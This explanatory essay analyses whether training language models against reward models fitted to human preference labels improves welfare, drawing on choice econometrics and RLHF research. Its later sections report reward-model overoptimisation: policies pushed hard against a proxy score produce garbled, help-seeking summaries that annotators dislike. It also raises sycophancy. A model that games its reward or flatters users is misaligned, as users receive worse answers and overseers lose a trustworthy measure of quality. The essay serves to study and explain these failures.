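# Does optimising reward models fitted to human preference labels improve human welfare?

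## What a preference label records and how a reward model uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. They show people pairs of answers and record their choices. They then fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by scoring answers, and train the language model to score highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one of several training stages. Another stage teaches the question-and-answer format, and a newer one rewards correct solutions in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check them. Human preferences matter most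 where no such check exists, for style and for qualities that are hard to put into numbers.

Training a model against a reward model fitted to human preference labels makes people better off only if their choices carry information about what is good for them and that information is not lost in the fitting or the training.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a traveller on the way to a sister's wedding asks a chatbot whether forty minutes is enough to change planes at a large airport. The chatbot gives two responses. Response A is a short, cheerful yes. In response B, which is longer, the chatbot warns that one in three passengers would miss the second flight and suggests booking a later one. The traveller, who has already paid for the ticket, picks A.

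The preference label records the prompt, the two responses, and the fact that the traveller chose A. It does not include the traveller's reasons or what happened at the airport. Some developers collect a little more. Lambert describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic on which annotators rated the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, though the developers reduced these ratings to a simple choice between the two responses before fitting a reward model. Annotators may be paid contractors or ordinary users whose chatbot occasionally shows them two replies.

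The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, the score r. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which economists know as the logit model:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, of the difference between the two scores. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as the difference increases.

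The formula follows from an account of choice called random utility. At the moment of choosing, something extra adds itself to each score: haste, mood, a phrase that happens to please. The person compares r(A) + ε(A) with r(B) + ε(B) and picks the larger. Let the two extras be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve on which the chance of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)), and write d for r(A) − r(B). If A's extra happens to equal z, then A wins whenever B's extra falls below z + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(z + d))). Averaging this over every possible z, with the Gumbel density exp(−z)·exp(−exp(−z)) as the weight, gives

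P = ∫ exp(−z) · exp[−exp(−z) · (1 + exp(−d))] dz

and the substitution w = exp(−z) turns the integral into that of exp[−w(1 + exp(−d))] from zero to infinity, which is 1 / [1 + exp(−d)].

The Bradley-Terry formula fits more than one explanation of why preference labels vary. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe one in which every annotator is perfectly consistent and judges each response by its utility plus a personal bias. Labels then vary only because the developer draws annotators at random from a population. They add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. A 73 to 27 split could therefore come from consistent annotators who differ from one another or from identical annotators who are inconsistent. This matters for welfare because the 27 may have been right about what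 was better for them in the first case, but made a mistake in the second.

Fitting proceeds by maximum likelihood: the developer adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For each label the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Take 100 people who compare A with B, of whom 73 choose A. At a score gap of d the average loss is

−0.73 log σ(d) − 0.27 log σ(−d)

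The average loss is 0.69 when A and B have the same reward. It rises to 0.86 when the gap is 3, because a gap that large implies 95% agreement, and the 27 dissenting labels then add a lot to the loss. The loss is lowest, at 0.58, when σ(d) = 0.73, which gives d = log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If 73% of people also choose a third response C over A, the gap between C and B must be about 2, and the model predicts that 88% would choose C over B even if nobody ever compared them.

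The gap of 1 does not determine either score. Adding 5 to both scores changes no predicted choice, and because people normally compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant could be added for each prompt without affecting the fit to the labels. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether A and B are both excellent or both dangerous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a toy example about whether to keep or replace an engine. The recovered rewards differ from the original ones by −0.76 at low mileage and by +0.10 at high mileage, but every preference probability stays the same.

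The derivation fixed the spread of the noise, so reward gaps are measured relative to that spread. If the noise were twice as large, the same pair would have half the gap. A gap therefore measures how reliably people agree, not how much is at stake. For example, a clumsy sentence that everybody notices can produce a larger gap than a dangerous error that most readers miss.

Real data sets seldom contain 100 judgements of one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast a public leaderboard, on which people compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, with reward modelling, where a given response typically appears in a single comparison. A reward model can be fitted to such sparse data only because it scores responses using features of their text, so A's score depends on how people chose among other responses that resembled it. If a response is unlike anything in the data, its score is an extrapolation.

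### From a score to a policy

The chatbot in training is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers train it to maximise

average of r − β · KL(policy, starting policy)

where the KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y · exp(t · r(y)), with t = 1/β

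Here t is the optimisation strength. If the starting policy gave A and B equal chances and the gap is 1, then at t = 1 the trained policy produces A 73% of the time, which matches the annotators' split. At t = 5 it produces A more than 99% of the time, even though about a quarter of the annotators preferred B.

The same formula can make very rare responses common. If the starting policy produced a response once in 10,000 tries, and that response scores 10 points above all the others, it makes up 69% of the output at t = 1. That score may be worthless if the data used to fit the reward model contained nothing like the response. This is why Rawat describes the penalty as a guard against drift into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

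Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same best response. This is correct for a system that generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When a policy is trained with a KL penalty, the size of the differences between scores also matters, because training balances higher scores against distance from the starting policy.

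Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. Lambert's derivation rearranges the formula for the best policy to show that a response's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so developers can use these log-ratios in the Bradley–Terry loss.

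### From travel forecasts to training targets

The mathematics is much older than chatbots. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a version with Gaussian noise in 1927. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry form in 1952, with a positive "strength" for each item where the reward model now has exp(r), and Duncan Luce gave a general theory of probabilistic choice in 1959. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a background paper to that year's economics prize, psychologists treated individual choice as random in itself. McFadden, an economist, instead assumed in 1974 that each person picks whatever maximises their utility, and attributed the randomness to factors the analyst cannot observe.

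In an essay for ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalls testing his choice model by forecasting use of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. His model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. A choice model can apparently predict very well while being wrong about why people choose.

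*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula into modern machine learning. The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers fitted a reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula, but added the assumption that any answer had a 10% chance of being random. In the original formula, the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap in reward between the clips grows. The researchers reasoned that people would still make some errors however obvious the better clip was. Other researchers soon applied the method to language models, training them to summarise texts and follow instructions.

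McFadden used the score to forecast train ridership, and Christiano used it as a training goal. A ridership forecast can be accurate even if riders are wrong about what serves them, because it only has to predict what they will do. Once a model is trained to raise the score, it matters whether people are right about what serves them.

### True and perceived utility

The true utility of a response, u, is how good it actually is for the person once its consequences are counted. Its perceived utility, v, is how good it seems to the person when they choose. Labels depend on v, so the reward model estimates v, up to the constant and the unit described above, and it estimates u only to the extent that the two agree. The traveller's A may have a much higher v than B but a much lower u. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of v more precise but would not bring it closer to u.

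McFadden accepts this distinction in the same essay for ACCESS Magazine. He writes that people's perceptions control their choices and that perceptions shift with context, especially when the options are unfamiliar, the choice requires thinking in probabilities, or some attribute is out of sight. For instance, drivers respond more to a parking charge than to their car's depreciation. All three conditions hold for the traveller, who faces an unfamiliar airport, a one-in-three risk and a cost that falls due tomorrow.

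He is also optimistic because people learn habits that keep their choices close to self-interest without having to calculate it. For example, an optical illusion can make St. Emilion look nearer than Margaux on a map of the Bordeaux wine country, but he doubts that many visitors go astray, because people learn to distrust their eyes and add up the distances. Such habits presumably form where people live with the results of their choices, though, and an annotator who clicks and moves on to the next pair doesn't get that feedback.

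### What welfare could mean

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. On preference theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they prefer. On hedonist theories, only the quality of a person's experience matters to their welfare. On objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge, health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

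The traveller's label is doubtful evidence of welfare on any of these theories. The traveller preferred A, but had asked the question because they wanted to be at the wedding. A hedonist would weigh a minute of relief against an evening in a transfer hall. An objective-list theorist would point to the missed wedding and the false belief. Only a very crude preference theory counts receiving the chosen response as a benefit in itself. But how well a label indicates welfare depends a good deal on the request. When someone asks for a joke, their reaction on reading it is most of what makes the response good or bad.

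Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are data about people's values, and that an AI system should serve those values rather than treat preferences as basic. On their account, a preference is only an ordering of two options, and it may express a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement. People construct preferences by assessing the options in terms of richer concepts, such as honesty or helpfulness, and weighing those assessments against each other where they can. Someone who knows the ordering but not the reasons for it cannot tell how the person would want it extended to a new case.

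Defenders of preferences can reply that the target was always informed preference, meaning what a person would choose with full knowledge and time to reflect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It covers the traveller, who would have chosen B if the risk had been vivid. They think it fails when people's values change, or when people have adapted their wants to an oppressive or addictive environment, because neither the earlier nor the later preferences are then better informed. They also concede that a single score can be adequate in narrow settings such as travel planning, where people readily weigh time against comfort. Their case against preferences is therefore stronger for an assistant that advises one person on many matters over years than for one that answers an isolated question.

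### Whose welfare

The traveller labelled responses to his or her own question, whereas a paid annotator would not be taking the flight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such annotators mostly judge whether a response is good of its kind, such as how well it follows the instructions or how harmless it is, rather than report what they want for themselves. This can help, because an annotator who has no stake in the ticket and works from guidelines that stress accuracy might well pick B. It can also hurt, because the annotator does not know about the wedding. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses, since this might encourage sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement beyond what the facts warrant.

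Annotators are a different group from the people who live with the trained policy, and they benefit from the training only to the extent that they, or people like them, later use the product. Other people may be harmed without taking part at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories. Those answers may be a fair guide to the users' own immediate welfare, but they leave out the effect on the writers. Similarly, if most annotators fail to notice a demeaning stereotype, the labels will barely reflect the harm to the people it demeans.

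### When optimisation would raise welfare

Optimising the score would raise average true utility if the following conditions held together.

1. Labels track true utility. What seems better at the moment of choosing is in fact better, and by a corresponding amount, so that v can stand in for u.
2. Errors are logit noise. Whatever else sways a choice is independent from one response to the next and has the Gumbel shape, so that it washes out over many labels. A weakness for confident prose that most annotators share would not wash out. It would enter the score as if it were quality.
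3. Developers read the score correctly, as a difference between responses to one prompt in units of noise. A high score does not certify that a response is good, and a wide gap does not show that much is at stake.
4. People are alike. The response that is best for one person who sends a prompt is best for the others who send it, annotators resemble users, and no cost falls on third parties.
5. The policy stays where the fit is good. Training does not carry it to responses so unlike the labelled ones that their scores are guesses.

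## How economists measure welfare when choosers were mistaken

Economists dealt with the gap between perceived and true utility long before chatbots existed, because buyers often choose products that differ from what they expected. For example, a streaming service may pass on its customers' data, or a car may burn more fuel than advertised. Courts and regulators then want to know how much worse off the buyers are. The economists who advise them often start from the same logit formula that developers use to fit reward models.

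### The surplus formula and Train's correction

Suppose a buyer faces several products, and product j looks as if it would give utility v(j). Each product also gets an independent Gumbel draw, as in the derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula, and the buyer takes the product with the highest total. Up to a constant, the average value of that highest total is

ln [exp(v(1)) + exp(v(2)) + …]

Economists call this expression the logsum. Dividing it by the utility of an extra dollar gives the standard logit measure of consumer surplus, in dollars. If product j improves slightly, the logsum rises by the improvement times the probability that a buyer picks j, so improving a product that nobody buys adds nothing to measured surplus.

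The logsum treats v as what buyers get. The economist Kenneth Train (2015), in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ*, set out how to measure surplus when they get something else. If u(j) is the utility that product j really delivers, and P(j) is the probability that a buyer chooses it on the strength of v, the corrected measure is

ln [exp(v(1)) + exp(v(2)) + …] + Σ P(j) · [u(j) − v(j)]

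The added term is the average surprise, and its probabilities depend only on v because buyers cannot act on what they do not know.

If a phone looks worth 2 but is really worth 0.5, and the alternative both looks and is worth 0, then 88% of buyers choose the phone. The logsum is 2.13 and the correction is −1.32, so buyers' average surplus is 0.81. With full information, 62% would have chosen the phone and average surplus would have been 0.97. Buyers get 1.32 less than they expected, but their mistaken choices reduce average surplus by only 0.17, since most would have chosen the phone anyway. This reduction always equals the KL divergence between the choices people made and the choices they would have made with full information, so it is never negative.

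*Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications* (McFadden, 2017) reports Train's video-streaming example. The data came from a survey in which 260 people each chose 11 times between four imaginary services and no service. The services differed in price, commercials, catalogue, how quickly new episodes arrived, and what the company did with customers' data. Train estimated that the average person would pay $2.71 a month to stop a service from sharing personal and viewing data with other companies. About a third of people liked such sharing because they valued the targeted offers that came with it. Train then supposed that Hulu, which he picked arbitrarily, had shared its subscribers' data without telling them.

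On these assumptions, Hulu's 6 million subscribers got a service worth $3.81 a month less to them, on average, than the one they thought they had chosen. That comes to $22.9 million a month, the net of $30.4 million in losses and $7.5 million in gains to subscribers who liked data sharing. The figure per subscriber is higher than $2.71 because only Hulu offered new episodes quickly, and people who wanted those also tended to dislike data sharing more than most. Because the people who pick a product are not a random sample of everyone, the correction has to weight each gap by the probability of choosing the product.

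The secrecy itself cost less, $16.5 million a month. Subscribers who would have chosen Hulu anyway lost nothing by not knowing. Those who would have gone elsewhere, 6.8% of the market, lost $13.0 million. People who would have joined Hulu had they known, because they liked the sharing, lost the other $3.5 million.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

McFadden calls the utility people act on decision utility (v) and the utility they get from the outcome experienced utility (u). The two differ when, for example, sellers hide or misdescribe features, buyers misjudge probabilities or act on a passing whim, or people form habits they did not foresee. Some things, such as public services, also affect well-being without affecting any purchase.

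McFadden does not conclude that economists should always use experienced utility, partly because they often can't measure it. He also argues that people who knew the risks and could have insured against them made an informed choice and can live with its consequences, and that compensating people for every bad outcome would encourage carelessness. This defence of decision utility is somewhat convincing for the traveller, who read B's warning before choosing A, but much less so for later users of the trained chatbot, who receive A without seeing the warning.

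When people choose badly because they are mistaken about facts, analysts can sometimes measure the loss. For example, people's choices among health-insurance plans indicate what medical costs they expect, and expense records show what similar people actually incur. Putting the actual costs into the fitted utility function gives the money people lost by choosing the wrong plan. But McFadden writes that economists have no accepted theory of welfare for cases where people's tastes change between the choice and the experience.

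### What happens as training pushes harder

A shop's range of products stays fixed while the analyst works. Training a chatbot changes how often each response appears, so the correction changes too. Assume that the reward model has learned v perfectly, so that any harm comes from the labels and not from the fit. With v in place of r, the formula for the trained policy becomes

π_t(y) = π_0(y) · exp(t · v(y)) / Z(t)

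where π_0 is the starting policy and Z(t) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a logit choice formula in which common responses have a head start. The highest value that the training objective can reach, which is average v minus the KL term divided by t, works out as ln Z(t) / t. That is a logsum. A developer who judges training by this number is measuring surplus without Train's correction.

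Let V(t) be the average perceived utility of the policy's responses and W(t) their average true utility. The logarithm of π_t(y) is ln π_0(y) + t · v(y) − ln Z(t), and its slope in t is v(y) − V(t), because the slope of ln Z(t) is V(t). Each response's probability therefore changes at the rate π_t(y) · [v(y) − V(t)], which means that responses that seem better than the current average become more common. Multiplying by u(y) and adding up over responses gives

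dW/dt = Σ π_t(y) · u(y) · [v(y) − V(t)] = Cov(u, v) under the current policy

If u = v, the covariance is a variance, so more optimisation never lowers average true utility. By the same argument, average perceived utility never falls, whatever u is. Labels leave an additive constant in v undetermined for each prompt, but this constant does not affect the covariance.

Errors do not necessarily reverse the gain either. If v = u + e, where e is the amount by which people overrate a response, then Cov(u, v) = Var(u) + Cov(u, e). If the errors are independent of true utility at the start, they stay independent during training, because exp(t · v) splits into exp(t · u) times exp(t · e). The slope is then Var(u), however large the errors are. So if most annotators overrate confident prose, but it is equally common in good and bad answers, their error would waste some of the training but would not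 make answers worse. Welfare falls when people overrate worse responses by enough for the negative Cov(u, e) to outweigh Var(u).

Suppose a policy can give three responses, each with a true utility u and a utility v as annotators perceive it. A is a good answer, with u = v = 2. B is vague and useless, with u = v = 0. C is a confident answer that contains a harmful mistake, with u = −1 and v = 3. The policy initially gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Annotators choose A over B 88% of the time and C over A 73% of the time, and their labels look perfectly consistent.

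| Optimisation strength t | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average perceived utility | Average true utility | Covariance of u and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 2.17 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 2.68 | −0.13 | −0.61 |

Training helps at first because B starts with a large share of the probability. Between t = 0 and t = 0.5, B's share falls by 28 percentage points, and A and C gain about 14 each. Since A adds 2 to true utility and C subtracts only 1, users are better off on average. Average true utility peaks just after t = 0.5. By t = 1, B has little probability left, and from then on C gains mainly from A. With accurate labels, the policy at t = 2 would have had an average true utility of 1.93.

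Only C has a gap between u and v, of −4, so Train's correction is −4 times C's share. It goes from −0.4 at the start to −2.8 at t = 2. A developer who tested the labels against true outcomes before training would have found a positive correlation of 0.39 and might have felt reassured. But that test covers responses from the starting policy, which rarely produces C.

### A stable objective and a changing one

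Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats RLHF as the same exponential reweighting and finds that it raises welfare when the objective is stable and the reward reflects true quality. Gans compares whole distributions of quality as well as averages, and this result is stronger than a rise in average quality because, under these conditions, RLHF also does not lower the chance that a response meets any given standard. When the reward departs from true quality, RLHF can amplify the error, as it does with C.

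Gans also identifies a "capability tax", a loss that arises even when the labels are accurate. Training concentrates the policy on one weighting of what matters, but other users, or the same users later, may want a different one. Suppose a brief response and a detailed one start out equally likely, and the brief one scores 1 point higher. A user who wants detail and asks for five drafts has a 97% chance of seeing at least one detailed draft before training, and a 3% chance after training at t = 5.

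Where objectives may change, Gans therefore favours models that learn facts or probabilities and leave the weighing of outcomes to a later step. For example, a strict school and a lenient publisher can use the same filter to estimate how likely a response is to be unsafe, then apply different cut-offs. But the later step takes effort, and people often do it badly. Gans cites research on radiologists who knew that an AI system's probabilities were well calibrated and still overrode many of them with their own less accurate judgements. In Gans's model, if people would use either kind of tool, building preferences into training is better when the attention it saves is worth more than the information it destroys. For example, someone who asks a chatbot a quick question would presumably rather get one answer than read five drafts.

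### Whether choices alone can reveal the error

Calculating the covariance requires u, but the labels record only v. Economists who study household saving have asked whether choices can still reveal people's interests. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, which rationalise what people do, from normative preferences, which represent their actual interests. It lists five signs that the two may differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times.

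Passive choice is the least relevant to preference labels. At four companies, 25% to 43% of employees had joined the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them and let them opt out. Annotators have to pick a response, so this kind of inertia can't affect their labels much.

Complexity is harder to avoid. In one data set that Beshears and colleagues cite, participation in retirement plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu, and people who do choose a complicated option may have misjudged its value. Annotators face a similar difficulty with long technical answers. People learn to pay their credit-card bills on time because they are charged for paying late, but annotators, like people saving for retirement, lack such feedback. Marketing, including branding, partly explains why some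 funds charge about ten times as much as others that track the same American share index. A chatbot's response is both product and advertisement, because the same text gives the advice and makes it sound convincing.

People's choices can also depend on when they make them. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who gives anything in the future half the weight of something immediate, and who can give up 4 to gain 6 one period later. Asked in advance, the person halves both amounts and agrees to invest, since −2 + 3 = 1. When the moment comes, the person halves only the gain and backs out, since −4 + 3 = −1. The two choices conflict, and they don't show which one was in the person's interest.

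Beshears and colleagues also describe six ways of estimating normative preferences, none of which they consider ideal. RLHF already uses two of them, because it requires an active decision and aggregates many decisions so that individual errors can cancel. But aggregation only works if the errors average out to about zero. Employees' tendency to put their retirement savings into their employer's stock is probably an error that doesn't average out. If most annotators overrate C, aggregation wouldn't remove that error either.

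The other methods need more than a record of which response someone picked:

- Analysts can give more weight to experienced choosers. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee one month cuts the chance of paying it the next month by a third.
- They can ask people what they think they ought to do. About 70% of American smokers said that they wanted to quit, which their purchases would never have shown.
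- They can rely on experts and well-trained choosers, although short doses of financial education changed people's decisions very little.
- They can model the mistakes explicitly, estimate them together with the preferences, and state which of the estimated motives count towards welfare. This forces the analyst to be clear about assumptions, but the answer may be wrong if the model of the mistakes is.

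Collecting more labels would not achieve the same thing. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks itself accordingly. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that the bags empty quickly and orders more and larger ones. It may predict very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

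Kleinberg and colleagues call inferring the mental state behind someone's behaviour an inversion problem, and compare it to sonar. Converting an echo's return time into a distance requires a theory of how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water, and collecting more echoes does not remove that need. Inferring mental states from behaviour also requires a theory, which has to come from psychology.

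Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the algorithm that ranks posts in a user's feed placed posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it did the same to posts by friends of another religion. Yet when surveyed about which posts they wanted to see, users valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own race or religion. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not have this bias. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to people scrolling through posts automatically but choosing friends deliberately. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure appeared to increase the bias.

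### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even unlimited data on behaviour would not be enough to infer a person's preferences. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function could be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour, because a planner can output the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

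In the worked example, the labels fix v at 2, 0 and 3 for responses A, B and C, up to a constant. If people judge correctly, so that u = v, average true utility rises throughout training. If they overrate C by 4, it rises and then falls. If they reliably prefer what is worse for them, so that u = −v, it falls from the start. Each label has the same probability in all three cases, so the labels do not determine even whether training helps or harms.

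Scientists normally resolve this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and some of the shortest programs describe absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing at all, or wants exactly whatever he or she does. Reversing both the wants and the planner makes an explanation barely longer. A sensible explanation, in which people want certain things and make characteristic mistakes, takes a much longer program. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, which has no settled definition. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but would apparently need to know that explanation first.

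Preferences may still be knowable despite this result. People regularly judge one another to be irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share some normative assumptions, which are assumptions about wants or biases that observation alone cannot supply.

Once someone supplies such an assumption, a few choices can be informative. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for false beliefs and for temptation by nearby pleasures. In one test, a simulated person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, and the program still gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version that ignored temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat one of the three trips as noise. The route often helps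 to identify temptation, because someone who heads for the café but stops at the doughnut shop on the way has probably given in to it. A preference label records only the final choice, so it gives this method much less evidence.

The assumption about how people choose also has to be roughly right. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) simulates people whose behaviour is a compromise between an impulsive system and a deliberate one. A standard method that assumes rational choice inferred the wrong goals and recommended interventions that left these people worse off. An adapted method recovered their goals, on the premise that a person's true goals are those of the deliberate system. Someone who thinks spontaneous pleasures matter in their own right could reject that premise, and behavioural data could not settle the dispute.

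Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range of possible answers. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that an analyst can use plausible restrictions to identify people's preferences exactly, or at least partially, when irrelevant features of a situation influence their choices. A developer could apply this idea by showing annotators the same advice in a confident tone and in a cautious one. If the tone changes their choices, and the developer assumes that tone does not affect the user's welfare, the difference in choices is a measure of error.

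Train's streaming calculation also depends on an assumption of this kind. He used the choices people made when the survey told them about data sharing to measure how much worse off the sharing made them. He also knew exactly which feature of the service Hulu's subscribers had been wrong about. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be to let people compare A and B again once they know what happened at the airport, and treat the change in their choices as an estimate of the gap between u and v.

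## Summaries of Reddit posts, where optimisation first helped and then harmed

Someone who compares two summaries of a short text can check them against the text before choosing, unlike the traveller who asked about a connecting flight and could not check the answer. Preference labels should therefore work well for summarising. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that they did, but that the benefit disappeared when training went too far.

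### Summaries that annotators preferred

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with their own short summary. They kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). More than half of the posts came from a relationships forum. They wanted the models to write summaries that would convey the post faithfully to someone who read only the summary.

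Annotators first wrote down what they thought each of two summaries meant, without having seen the post. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and dismissed the annotators who performed worst. On a sample of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

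The project produced 64,832 comparisons. The researchers used them to fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, trained policies against these with a KL penalty, and asked annotators to compare the new summaries with the ones the posters had written. Annotators preferred the summaries of a trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate posters' summaries, 43% of the time. They preferred those of a trained policy with 6.7 billion parameters about 70% of the time. This was partly because its summaries were longer, but after adjusting for length the figure was still about 65%.

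Preference labels also did better than the usual automatic measure, ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they chose by reward model score.

### Summaries that only the reward model preferred

The researchers then varied the KL penalty to change how strongly they optimised a policy against one fixed reward model, an earlier version than the one behind their main results. Under light optimisation, annotators liked the summaries more than before. Under stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement but annotators liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their judgements. The covariance result links this change of sign to falling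 quality, measured here by annotators' judgement.

Stiennon and colleagues printed some summaries from a policy with a KL of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for their two main policies. For a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month, the summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help, as did nearly all the others. These summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts, but they were unpleasant to read.

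The pleas for help probably arise because many posts in the training data ask for advice. In a separate test, the researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not looking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the posters' summaries. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time, while one with 6.7 billion parameters did so only about 25% of the time. Reward models also tended to score longer summaries higher. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

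Annotators did not share these mistakes. That is why the researchers could discover the problem simply by asking annotators to judge the new summaries.

### From summaries to instructions

Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to many kinds of requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank responses, mostly to prompts that customers had sent to the company's models. The result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators preferred its responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. When GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

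A second group of annotators, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did, so the policy had learned more than the tastes of a few contractors. On tasks where a response should only use information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, annotators found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's responses, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. This is better evidence about welfare than a preference is, because an invented fact can harm a reader who likes the response. However, annotators can only count the inventions they notice.

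### A model in place of the people

Tracing the rise and fall in quality precisely would take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a model play the part of the people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters that the InstructGPT team had fitted to human labels, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model.
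2. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred.
3. They fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score of its responses along the way.

They optimised against the proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They mostly ran it without a KL penalty, because they had found that the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. For both methods, they measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n,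 the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted it well. Each has a coefficient α for the early gain and a coefficient β for the later loss. The rest of the table follows from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
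| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
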